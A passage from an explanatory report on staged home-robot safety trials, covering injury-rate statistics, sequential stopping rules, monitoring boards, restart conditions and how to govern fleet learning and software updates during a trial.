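| After no injuries in 12,000 hours | 1 per 14,000 | 1 per 112,000 |
| After three injuries in 12,000 hours | 1 per 3,500 | 1 per 28,000 |

A company might arrive at the optimistic prior by treating 100,000 hours of simulation as if they had taken place in homes. If stage 3 then produced three injuries, or one per 4,000 hours, a board that accepted this prior would still estimate one per 28,000 hours, a seventh of the observed rate, because the simulated hours would outweigh the trial's.

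Insurers face the same difficulty when a driverless-car company expands. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) examines how much weight to give a car's record once its operating conditions change, using Waymo's mileage as its example. A robot's monitoring board could agree on such weights before stage 3. If it counted an hour in a mock apartment as a tenth of an hour in a home, the 100 hours required before stage 1 would count as ten. Simulated hours might count for nothing, and hours with an older software version might count only partly. Realistic discounting leaves very little earlier evidence about injury rates, so the board should distrust any calculation whose result depends mostly on the prior.

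### What 100 homes can settle

A trial of this size can measure minor injuries reasonably well. If the robot pinches 12 fingers in 12,000 hours, the true rate is probably between one per 570 hours and one per 1,900, though the range widens somewhat once the board allows for clustering. The trial can also detect a robot that sends someone to a doctor every few hundred hours.

Stage 3 cannot show that deaths and disabling injuries are rare enough, so the company has to prevent them by design, as the stage 1 rules on stoves and knives do. Slow arms guard against crushed hands, and a stable base guards against falls. Whenever the company relaxes one of these limits, it loses an assurance that stage 3 cannot provide.

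Follow-up after sale can supply the missing hours quickly. If 10,000 buyers each used a robot for four hours a day, they would accumulate 3 million hours in 75 days. But if the true rate were one injury per 4,000 hours, which a stage 3 without injuries does not quite exclude, the robots would injure about 750 people. The company should therefore limit its early sales. Selling to 500 homes in the first month would yield 60,000 hours, enough to rule out rates above one injury per 20,000 hours if nobody was hurt and clustering was slight.

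The register of buyers also needs a comparison group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a follow-up study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the researchers could have ruled out a rate above 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases regardless of the drug, so they also recruited a similarly sized group of patients who had not taken it.

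The register must also record hours of use. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because the other robotaxi companies published little or nothing about their mileage. They want monthly mileage reports to be compulsory. A home robot can log its own hours, so companies have little excuse for publishing injury figures without hours of use.

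## Deciding in advance when to stop

Near the end of stage 3, when buyers are waiting, almost any injury can look like bad luck, so the company and its monitoring board should write the stopping rules before the first delivery. Medical researchers were slow to learn this. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials. The organisers of 33 trials had looked at results while the trial was running, but 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

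### From one movement to the whole trial

Most halts should be small ones, and a robot should be easier to stop than to restart.

| What stops (illustration) | Example | Who may order it | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One movement | The arm swings towards a resident's face | Anyone in the home; the operator; the robot's safety controller | The operator, with a resident's agreement |
| One robot | It drops two glasses in a day | Any adult in the home; the operator; an engineer | An engineer who has inspected it, with the household's agreement |
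| One task in every home | Robots in two homes pull a cloth off a table | The company's safety officer; any board member | The safety officer, once the board agrees |
| A stage | Minor injuries reach a limit set in advance | The safety officer; the board | The board |
| The whole trial | A resident goes to hospital | The safety officer; the board; a regulator with that power | The board, and the regulator if it ordered the halt |

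A resident should never have to give a reason for stopping a robot. The company needs to be able to stop a task in every home because all the robots run the same policy, so a fault found in two homes probably exists in the other 98. If the board halts a stage, the company may be able to return to the limits of an earlier one. If it halts the trial, every robot goes to its safe state and stays there until the board has reviewed the evidence.

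Stopping rules in drug trials have similar levels. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* calls for rules for one volunteer, for a group on the same dose, for moving to the next part, and for the whole trial. Each rule must specify whether the halt is temporary or final.

### Events that halt everything

In the illustrative trial, any of these would halt every robot on the day the company learned of it:

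- an injury at level 4 or 5 (hospital admission, lasting harm or death) that the robot may have caused
- a near miss that could have killed someone
- a safeguard that stopped working without anyone noticing
- an outsider taking control of a robot
- evidence that someone at the company hid or altered an incident report

The words "may have caused" prevent a long argument about blame while the robots keep running. The EMA likewise counts reactions that are at least possibly related to the drug. In trials on healthy volunteers, it asks for a halt after one serious reaction, or after severe reactions in two people in the same group, even if they affect different organs. A home trial could similarly halt stage 3 after two injuries that need medical treatment, even if one was caused by a broken glass and the other by a closing gripper.

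A silent failure belongs on the list even if nobody is hurt. Suppose an engineer finds that the force sensors on eight robots have been reading zero for a week. The safety case assumed the arm would stop when its sensors detected a cord tightening, which those eight arms could not have done that week. The company also doesn't know whether the sensors on the other 92 robots work, or how many of its incident-free hours depended on luck.

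American rules for trials of medical devices are too slow to copy. According to eCFR, the US government's online compilation of regulations, a company must end any part of a trial that poses an unreasonable risk within five working days of deciding that it does, and within 15 working days of first hearing about the harm. Fifteen working days is three weeks, in which the robots in stage 3 would run for 8,400 hours, or 70% of the stage. A robot can stop in seconds, so the company should stop the robots before investigating.

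### How many pinched fingers are too many

Minor injuries need a different rule, because even a good robot will cause a few. Suppose the board accepts one minor injury per 6,000 robot-hours. Stage 3 lasts 12,000 hours, so a robot with exactly that rate would cause two injuries on average, and six or more only 1.7% of the time. Six injuries are therefore good evidence that the robot's true rate is higher than the board accepts.

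A board that waits for the final count does not protect anyone during the stage. It would also miss many dangerous robots. A robot that injures people at three times the acceptable rate would cause six injuries on average, but would have only a 55% chance of reaching a threshold of six.

Checking every week can stop an unsafe robot sooner than a single check at the end, but it also raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose the board halts the stage if it sees three injuries by the end of week one, four by week two, five by week three, or six by the end of the stage. A robot at the acceptable injury rate has less than a 2% chance of reaching each limit, but a 3.5% chance of reaching at least one, which is twice the false-alarm rate of a single check at the end.

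Each additional check raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't there. Pocock calculated this chance for researchers who compare two equally good treatments and apply the usual 5% test at every check. It is 8% with two checks, 14% with five, 19% with ten, and 25% with twenty.

### A test that allows for constant checking

The statistician Abraham Wald published a solution in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares how well two injury rates explain the results so far, and can be updated after every robot-hour. Here the two rates are the acceptable one, 1 per 6,000 hours, and a dangerous one three times as high, 1 per 2,000. After n injuries in t hours, the score is the logarithm of how much more probable those results are at the dangerous rate:

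score = n × ln 3 − t / 3,000

Each injury adds 1.1 to the score, because injuries are three times as likely at the dangerous rate as at the acceptable one. Every 3,000 hours subtracts 1, because the dangerous rate exceeds the acceptable rate by 1 injury per 3,000 hours.

The board then chooses two error rates. Let α be the chance of halting an acceptable robot, here 5%, and β the chance of clearing a dangerous one, here 10%. Wald's limits, as *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) gives them, are:

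halt at ln((1 − β) / α) = ln 18 ≈ 2.89

clear at ln(β / (1 − α)) ≈ −2.25

Between the limits, the trial continues.

| Injuries so far (illustration) | Halt if they all happen within | Results favour the acceptable rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6,750 hours |
| 1 | – | 10,050 hours |
| 2 | – | 13,350 hours |
| 3 | 1,200 hours | 16,650 hours |
| 4 | 4,500 hours | Later still |
| 5 | 7,800 hours | Later still |
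| 6 | 11,100 hours | Later still |

Three injuries within 1,200 hours would halt stage 3 on its third day. The same three spread over the month would not.

Wald's error rates hold only if the test continues until it reaches a limit, but stage 3 often ends before then. Within 12,000 hours, a robot at the acceptable rate has about a 54% chance of being cleared and a 2% chance of a false halt. A robot at the dangerous rate has a 53% chance of a halt and a 6% chance of being cleared. For either robot, the result is still undecided more than 40% of the time. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that medical researchers rarely adopted Wald's test partly because it has no fixed end.

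The plan therefore has to specify what happens if the result is undecided. The safest rule is to bar the company from selling the robot yet but let it continue the trial in the same 100 homes. After two injuries, fewer than four extra days without another would be enough to reach a decision.

*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* identifies two other limitations. Researchers must know the normal rate of harm and specify how much higher the dangerous rate is. The normal rate is less of a problem for a robot board, which chooses an acceptable rate as a matter of policy. But nobody knows beforehand whether a faulty robot will be twice as dangerous or ten times as dangerous.

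A later version of the test avoids this by comparing the acceptable rate with whichever higher rate best fits the results. American vaccine-safety monitors use it on weekly data. It can raise an alarm too easily at the start, since one pinched finger in the first 107 robot-hours of stage 3 would halt the stage. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculated the effect of requiring a minimum number of people to be harmed before the test can raise an alarm. One of their cases has two expected events, as stage 3 does. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the ordinary version detects a tripled risk 56% of the time, and a version that requires at least three events detects it 65% of the time. The alarm comes slightly later, after an average of about 5,300 robot-hours instead of about 4,700.

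This version suits stage 3 better than Wald's because it catches more dangerous robots within the month. The board would have to accept a false-halt rate of 5% instead of 2%, and would still need a separate rule for clearing the robot.

All these figures assume injuries are independent. If one household's narrow kitchen leads to three pinched fingers, the board might halt 100 robots over a problem in one home. It should still halt them, but the investigation may be short. The injury count can also change later, for example when a resident reports an old bruise. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* warns that most sequential methods assume earlier data stay the same. The board should enter late reports under the date of the injury, recalculate, and halt if the corrected score has crossed the limit.

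### A lower bar for harm than for success

Medical trials more often check results at a few planned times, and two methods are common for dividing the allowance for false alarms among those checks. Pocock's boundary uses the same threshold at every check. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary uses extremely strict thresholds early on and a final one almost as lenient as in a trial with a single check. With five checks, a result counts under Pocock's boundary if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 1.6% of the time, and the final O'Brien–Fleming threshold is about 4% (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023, *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*).

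The difference is greatest early on. *Online Causal Inference with Application to Near Real-Time Post-Market Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (2021) gives formulas for spreading a 5% allowance over time. Under these formulas, a Pocock-type rule has used 1.8 percentage points a quarter of the way through, while an O'Brien–Fleming-type rule has used less than 0.01. In stage 3, a board using O'Brien–Fleming to look for harm could hardly ever halt the trial in the first week, however badly that week went. According to the same paper, researchers monitoring safety have mostly used Pocock's boundary, while O'Brien–Fleming is common in studies of whether a treatment works.

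A robot board should make the same distinction, because halting a good robot only delays the company by some weeks, while clearing a dangerous one may let the company sell thousands before anyone notices. The board should therefore be ready to halt for harm at any time, but should never end stage 3 early because the results look good. Even if the minor-injury test favours the acceptable rate after 6,750 clean hours, the remaining 5,250 may reveal a rarer and worse fault.

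By this reasoning, the conventional error rates in the example are the wrong way round, because they allow twice as many missed dangers as false halts. If the board swapped them, three injuries within about 3,130 hours would halt the stage, and it would take about 8,670 hours without an injury to favour the acceptable rate.

### What a medical monitoring board does

A medical board usually includes doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician, and sometimes an ethicist or a patient. The trial's sponsor convenes it and receives its recommendations, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024).

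Company staff can attend the open part of a data monitoring committee's meeting, which covers matters such as recruitment. In the closed session, only committee members and an independent statistician see the results for each treatment group. Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* notes that FDA wants separate minutes of the two sessions and can ask for them after the trial. Pocock explained that the results are kept secret because doctors who keep seeing interim results may start to treat the trial differently.

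A robot company has the raw data because it runs the robots, so the results can't be hidden from it to the same extent. But it can keep the running injury score from its operators and from the people who classify incidents. Someone who knows that one more injury will halt the stage may be tempted to record a pinched finger as a near miss.

Ciolino and colleagues advise against treating statistical limits as binding, because a board should weigh them with everything else it knows about the trial. This is sensible for drugs, where stopping may deprive sick patients of a treatment that works. A trial of a robot that folds laundry should halt automatically when it reaches a limit, and the board should then decide whether to restart it. The company's contracts with the households should also require it to halt when the board advises it to. Otherwise the company could overrule the board when it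 most wanted to continue.

### A trial that stopped a third of the way through

The EARLY trial tested the drug atabecestat in people at risk of Alzheimer's disease who did not yet have symptoms. Ciolino and colleagues report that it was meant to enrol 1,650 people but ended after enrolling 557, because some had developed serious rises in liver enzymes. Everyone stopped taking the drug immediately, but the researchers followed them for another six months and confirmed that the drug had also worsened their thinking within three months of starting it, more so at the higher dose.

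Nearly 1,100 more people were due to join the trial, some to take a placebo and the others the drug. Stopping early spared those who would have taken the drug possible harm to their livers and minds. It also meant that the trial could not properly answer its original question, whether years of treatment would delay the disease, but that was a small loss given what the researchers found.

Follow-up in a home trial should continue after the board halts the robots. Households should keep their injury diaries for another 30 days, and engineers should finish reviewing the video, which might show that residents had been tripping over the robot more often than anyone had reported.

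### Who would sit on a robot board, and who would pay

No profession yet trains people to monitor home robots. A board could include a roboticist, a statistician, an emergency doctor who treats household injuries, a home-care worker, and someone to represent visitors and neighbours. None of them should own shares in the company or hope to work for it. It may be hard to find a roboticist who qualifies, because the field is so small.

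The board's work is affordable. If five members each spent five hours a week on the trial for 16 weeks at $200 an hour, their fees would total $80,000, or about $5.40 per robot-hour. The company would normally pay, so it should deposit the whole sum with a university or an insurer before the trial. Members should receive the full fee even if the trial stops in its first week, because otherwise they would have a financial reason to keep it going. An insurer could also pay for the board directly, since it loses money when robots hurt people, but it may care less about harms that rarely lead to claims, such as privacy breaches. If several companies shared a standing board, its members could learn from one company's accidents before judging the next company's trial.

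The law may not require any of this. Even for drugs and devices, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), FDA regulations require a monitoring committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, such as people who arrive at hospital unconscious. A home trial also exposes people who have not consented, which is a good argument for requiring a committee there too.

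### Conditions for restarting

Suppose a stage 3 robot loses its connection in a dark hallway and stops, as it should. A resident trips over it, breaks her wrist and needs surgery. The board halts the trial and sets three conditions.

The company must find the cause. Engineers recreate the accident in a mock apartment with the same software and lighting, and show that someone walking down the hallway cannot see the robot in time.

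The engineers must then test a fix. They add lights and a warning sound that run on a separate battery. They repeat the test with the old design to confirm that the problem still appears, then test the new design 60 times, cutting the connection at different points. They also check that the lights don't blind the cameras and that the sound doesn't startle people into falling.

Finally, the company repeats a stage. After a severe injury, the trial goes back to stage 2, where the company tries the new design in 20 homes for 30 days. The 12,000 hours of stage 3 then restart from zero.

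Drug trials are stricter on this point. If a dose triggers a stopping rule, the EMA allows researchers to try a lower dose but not to repeat the same one. Unlike a drug, a robot can be repaired, so the company may try the same tasks again if it has fixed the fault. If it cannot find the cause, it should follow the drug rule and permanently remove the task or lower the limits.

The number of attempts also needs a limit. If a dangerous robot has a 10% chance of being cleared on each attempt, and the fixes between attempts change nothing, it has a 27% chance of being cleared at least once in three attempts. The illustrative trial would end permanently after two halts with the same cause.

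### Pressure to carry on

A halt in stage 3 leaves 100 robots idle while the company keeps paying its operators and engineers. Investors may be waiting for the results, and a rival may launch first. EMA states that researchers should not compromise safety to get data faster or for logistical reasons, but a company also needs practical ways to resist these pressures. It can set aside money for at least one long halt and avoid announcing a sales date until stage 3 is over.

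Residents may also want to continue. Ten of the stage 3 homes belong to disabled adults, and after three weeks one of them may rely on the robot to pick up whatever she drops. If a halt would leave her without help, she has a good reason not to report a bruise. The American device rules address a related problem by requiring a company that removes a researcher from a trial to get its device back unless that would endanger a patient. A robot that may be unsafe should still stop, so the company should pay for a human helper for the same hours until the planned end of the stage. This would take at most 1,200 hours across those ten homes, or $42,000 at $35 an hour, even if the halt came on the first day.

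As critics point out, fixed rules will sometimes halt a useful trial by chance. For example, a robot that puts someone in hospital only once per 100,000 hours on average has an 11% chance of doing so during stage 3. No rule can prevent every false alarm, but requiring at least three minor injuries before the statistical test can halt the stage prevents those based on only one or two.

The delay from a false alarm depends on how quickly the board can clear the robot. If a false halt has a 5% chance of occurring and takes two weeks to resolve, the company loses less than a day on average. EMA lets researchers resume without fresh approval if their review meets conditions set in advance, and a robot board could do the same when it finds that the robot did not cause the injury. The alternative is to let the company decide case by case, after it has seen the results and knows what a halt would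 cost.

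## Updating and training the robot during the trial

When a company repairs a robot after a halt, the robot returns to people's homes with different software from what it ran during the earlier hours of the trial. Companies also want to change robots that have caused no trouble, because robots can learn a great deal from use.

Robots can learn during a trial in three ways. In fleet learning, the maker gathers recordings from many robots, retrains the policy and sends every robot the same update. In home adaptation, one robot adjusts to one household's rooms and belongings. In reinforcement learning, or trial and error, a robot varies its movements and learns from a reward which ones work. Companies often combine these methods, for example by pooling the results of trial and error across a fleet.

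### Practice makes robots faster

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained two-armed robots at the American company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. The robot attempts a task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over remotely to correct a mistake. A second network learns from recordings of these attempts to predict how long the robot still needs to finish. A movement counts as good if it brings the robot closer to finishing than the network expected. The team then retrains the policy, the network that controls the robot, with each movement labelled as good or not, and prompts it for good movements when the robot is at work.

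Training more than doubled the number of espresso and mixed laundry tasks the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failures. For T-shirts and shorts, the team collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds, with no human corrections, and hourly output rose by 50%. For box assembly, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections. Hourly output fell after the first round, so a company that released that round's policy would have sent its customers a slower robot. After the second round, output was twice its starting level.

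The reward deducts a point for every time step and a large amount for a failed attempt, but nothing for passing close to someone's hand. The team measured speed and success, so the results don't show whether practice made the robot safer or more dangerous to stand beside.

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a quicker method, in which the large model stays frozen and a small network learns to edit its movements. After 15 minutes of robot data, half of the robot's attempts to plug in an Ethernet cable were faster than any of the human demonstrations. The small network tends to stay close to the frozen model's movements, which discourages wild attempts but does not cap speed or force.

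### When every robot learns from every home

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 robots practise eight tasks for four hours, about 60 robot-hours in all. The tasks included slicing fruit and brewing tea with hot water. A central computer retrained one shared policy on all the robots' attempts and sent them the updated policy every 50 training steps. The average score reached 95%, compared with 76% for a policy trained only to imitate people. Staff could take over to correct a robot, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety.

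*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that packed phones and accessories into boxes, making 9,834 attempts over 660 robot-hours in one working day. Operators watched for danger, marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the tables, but did not steer the robots. When an attempt failed, the software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end, found similar moments in successful attempts by any robot, and trained more heavily on those successful moments. The success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured in 120 attempts on two robots that had taken no part in the training.

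The same pooling could spread one home's habits to a hundred others. Suppose the residents of one flat always step aside for the robot. Its attempts succeed, so the whole fleet learns to keep moving towards people, including a disabled resident in another home who cannot get out of the way in time. Judging attempts only by whether the robot finished the task makes this worse. If the arm brushes past someone's hand but the plate reaches the dishwasher, the attempt counts as a success and every robot learns to copy it. A home trial should therefore mark any attempt with a near miss as a failure.

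Training on data from too few robots can also make a robot worse. Training with eight robots lowered success on phone packing and stool assembly, possibly because the robots had not encountered enough variety. Stage 1 of the illustrative trial has only five homes, so a company that retrained only on data from those homes could easily make the robot worse for stage 2.

### Skills that disappear

Training a robot on new tasks can erase what it learned earlier. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught a real robot arm five tasks one after another. By the end, its average score was 31.4 out of 100, and its score on the second task was zero. When the team mixed stored examples of earlier tasks into each round of training, the average was 97.2.

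*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports more encouraging results from simulation. Keeping 2% of the old examples was often enough to limit forgetting, and a little retraining quickly restored skills that seemed lost. But without stored examples these models also forgot a great deal, so both studies support keeping some. Quick recovery is less helpful in a home, because someone has to notice the lost skill before the robot can be retrained.

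An update that improves one skill can damage another that matters more for safety. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), training a robot only on examples of picking things up cut its success at placing them to zero. The illustrative robot is supposed to put down any plate it is carrying if it loses its connection, and an update meant to improve its grip could leave it unable to do that.

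### A different robot in each home

A robot can be adapted to a home without practising near people. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) starts with a short video of the workspace, from which software builds a digital copy. A planner generates practice movements in the copy with the objects in varied positions, and the team retrains the policy on these movements before the real robot moves. *Splat2Act* (2026) describes a similar method that trains first on hundreds of public objects and then on the user's scans of their own. This is the safest way for a robot to practise, although a digital copy may get something important wrong, such as the weight of a pitcher.

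*VLRLA* (2026) keeps the model's parameters fixed but has the robot act on a memory of its earlier attempts and rewards, so its behaviour can change without retraining. A trial's definition of a software version therefore has to include this memory, along with the policy, any standing instructions and the safeguard settings.

If each of the 100 homes in stage 3 adapted its robot, the trial would test 100 different robots for 120 hours each. A month without injuries in one home would rule out only injury rates above one per 40 hours for that home's robot. The company should limit adaptation during the trial to facts it can list and check, such as which shelf the plates go on, and keep the way the robot moves the same in every home.

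### Limits on exploration

Trial and error is the hardest kind of learning to allow in a home because the robot has to try movements with unknown results. Sinha and colleagues point out that collecting the data to teach robots to behave safely in dangerous situations may require putting people and robots in danger. The fleet studies relied on trained staff to watch the robots, and a company can't hand that job to residents.

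The illustrative trial would allow exploration, in which the robot deliberately varies its movements beyond the approved policy's usual ones, only in simulation and mock apartments. A company that wanted to allow exploration in homes would need at least three limits.

The robot must not explore while a bystander is in the home or while anyone is within its reach. A resident may have agreed to live with the robot, but she cannot anticipate a movement that the robot has never made before.

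Training must also be unable to change the limits on speed, force and operating scope. A separate controller should enforce these limits, and the policy should have no access to its settings. Tsai and colleagues' approach allows for failures in the parts that carry out tasks, but requires that those parts cannot bypass the safety mechanism. A filter that depends on cameras is a weaker safeguard. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested one in simulation, where it reduced collisions from 66% to 27%. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends training a policy with the same filter it will have in deployment, so that it learns to avoid movements the filter would override. A company that later changes the filter should therefore also retest the policy.

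The third limit is an automatic freeze on learning when errors or interventions rise. If 100 robots normally have five near misses a day in total, the system could stop learning and return to the last approved version on any day when the count reaches ten. If the true rate doubled, this rule would trigger a freeze within three days about 90% of the time. Chance alone would trigger one about once a month, but a false freeze disrupts the trial much less than a halt would, because the robots keep working.

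### From retraining to release

Fleet updates need a procedure that starts by classifying the change.

| Change (illustration) | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on movement | New wording in the app | Rerun the fixed tests |
| Retrained policy, same scope | A better grip on wet plates | Complete every step below |
| Changed safeguard or limit | Faster arms; a different scope check | Revise the safety case, get the board's agreement, then complete every step |
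| Wider scope | Knives; rooms with children | Start a new stage |

In these trials, a retrained policy always goes through the full procedure. California's rules for driverless cars differ in that they list seven changes that require a new application, and software updates are not among them.

The company first reruns a fixed set of tests, including the 60 runs for each cause in the hazard analysis and a check of every existing skill. Engineers must never train the robot on these tests, because the scores could then improve without the robot getting any safer.

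The new version then runs silently beside the old one, receiving the same camera images and proposing movements while the old version controls the motors. A week of this in 100 homes gives 2,800 hours of comparison without changing how the robots move. Reviewers look at the moments when the two versions disagree most and at any proposal that the scope check would have blocked. This is a good way to find errors such as mistaking a hot mug for a cold one, but reviewers will often miss clumsiness because the new version never has to deal with the results of its own movements.

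Next, the company releases the update to a few homes, chosen at random, and compares them with the rest. Suppose the old version has 1.25 near misses per 100 hours. If the update is equally safe, the company would expect 3.5 near misses in ten homes over one week. Rolling back at eight would wrongly reject such an update about 3% of the time, but would catch one with twice the near-miss rate only 40% of the time. A test this small can reveal gross faults, but it cannot show that the update is as safe as the old version. With 20 homes over two weeks, the company would expect 14 near misses and could roll back at 22, which would keep the false-alarm rate the same and catch the worse update about 89% of the time.

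If the comparison goes well, engineers install the update on the robots in the other homes. Otherwise, the updated robots return to the old version, which each has kept in storage. They should switch only while parked with empty grippers, and should also restore the old memory and settings. Engineers also need to warn residents, since someone used to the new version waiting for her may step in front of the old one.

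Each update goes through a few days of fixed tests, a week of silent running and two weeks in 20 homes, which takes more than three weeks in total. A company that retrains every week would have to skip most of its versions.

### A plan that regulators approve in advance

Makers of AI medical devices face the same problem, and since 2022 American law has expressly allowed them to use predetermined change control plans. When a maker applies to sell a device, it includes a plan describing the changes it expects to make later. If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and does not change the device's intended use. FDA's guidance for AI devices divides the plan into three parts, which a robot company could adapt.

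| Part of the plan | Home-robot version (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Retrain the policy to drop fewer dishes; no new tasks, objects, rooms or people; the same version in every home |
| Protocol for making them | Which recordings the company may use; how many old examples it mixes in; fixed tests and pass marks; the order of release; the number of near misses that triggers a rollback |
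| Assessment of their impact | What could get worse, such as a tighter grip on a finger; how several updates might interact |

FDA also asks makers to specify whether a change will be the same on every device, as in fleet learning, or differ from site to site, as in home adaptation. Under the plan, a company must define what counts as a bad update before it has an update it wants to release.

The comparison is imperfect because FDA approves these plans for devices it has already judged fit to sell. Each update can therefore be checked against an acceptable version. A robot in stage 2 has not yet been judged safe enough, so an update could match the previous version and still be too dangerous. For this reason, the monitoring board should approve the plan for one stage at a time.

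### How much old evidence counts

Suppose the company skipped the slow release and updated all 100 homes every week. Each version would run for about 2,800 hours, and the board would have to decide how much to count the hours from earlier versions. Here are three possible answers after four weeks without an injury, before correcting for the similarity between hours in the same home.

| Rule (illustration) | Hours that count | Rules out more than one injury per |
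|---|---|---|
| Start again with each version | 2,800 | 930 hours |
| Halve the credit with each update | 5,250 | 1,750 hours |
| Carry everything over | 11,200 | 3,700 hours |

Starting again after each update is the most cautious rule, but it discards hours that are still informative, such as those that tested the brakes before an update that only changed how the robot folds towels. Full carry-over keeps those hours but assumes that no update made the robot more dangerous, which is what the trial should be checking. It can also miss small increases that add up. If each of ten updates raised the injury rate by 10%, the final rate would be 2.6 times the original, but comparisons between consecutive versions would probably not detect the rise. The company should therefore always compare a new version with both the previous version and the one that began the stage.

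The trial could give partial credit for hours run before an update, but nobody knows the right fraction. If each update halved the accumulated hours, the total could never exceed 5,600, however long the trial ran. A company might instead propose to base the fraction on the silent run, claiming 98% of the old hours if the two versions proposed the same movements 98% of the time. But all the new injuries might come from the 2% of the time when the versions differed.

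It is better to decide separately for each hazard how much the hours before an update should count. If an update changes only where the robot puts plates, the earlier hours are still good evidence about the force of its arms, which a separate controller limits, but poor evidence about whether it will leave a plate on the edge of a table. The board can make these decisions from the hazard analysis before it sees the results. For this to work, the log has to record which version chose each movement, as the system for the 96 robots did.

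The board should keep one running injury score across all versions of the robot to decide when to halt, and use only the clean hours that count for the latest version to decide whether the robot may move to the next stage. If each update reset the injury score, a company could avoid a halt by updating often. Under the sequential test, a robot that causes minor injuries at the dangerous rate has a 53% chance of triggering a halt during stage 3. Resetting the score every week would lower that chance to about 23%.

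### Should the model stay frozen for a whole stage?

The main argument for freezing the software is that all 12,000 hours of stage 3 then come from the same version. With weekly updates, the company would need about 430 homes to collect that many hours on each version. Freezing also makes accidents easier to investigate, because every home has the same software.

Freezing the software may leave people living with a fault that engineers already know how to fix. The company can often remove the affected task instead. If the robots keep dropping wet glasses, it can take glasses out of the scope that day and still count the hours spent on other tasks. Because a cleaner result does not justify keeping a household exposed to a known hazard, the company should release new software if nothing else will remove the danger. It should run the fixed tests before the release and restart the 12,000 hours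 afterward.

A freeze also delays learning, and the gains from learning can be large. The delay matters less in the illustrative trial, because its consent rules already keep footage out of training until 30 days after the stage ends. Newer models also need less retraining to take on new work. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports a model that follows new instructions and performs tasks that were not in its training data. This ability makes a frozen robot more useful, but the company then has to freeze the operating scope as well as the model.

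A company may not control the model it needs to freeze. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a service that lets other companies adapt its models and run them from the cloud on their own robots. A trial that uses such a service needs a contract that bars the supplier from changing the model during a stage.

The most serious objection to the freeze is that the software on buyers' robots will not be frozen. It may change in the first month after sale, so stage 3 would test a version that is soon replaced. This is a reason to test the update procedure as well, after the 30 days with frozen software and before the first sale. The company could take one retrained version through every step of the procedure in the same 100 homes. If a problem that the fixed tests and the silent run had missed then appeared in the homes, the company would have to fix the procedure before selling robots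 that depend on it.
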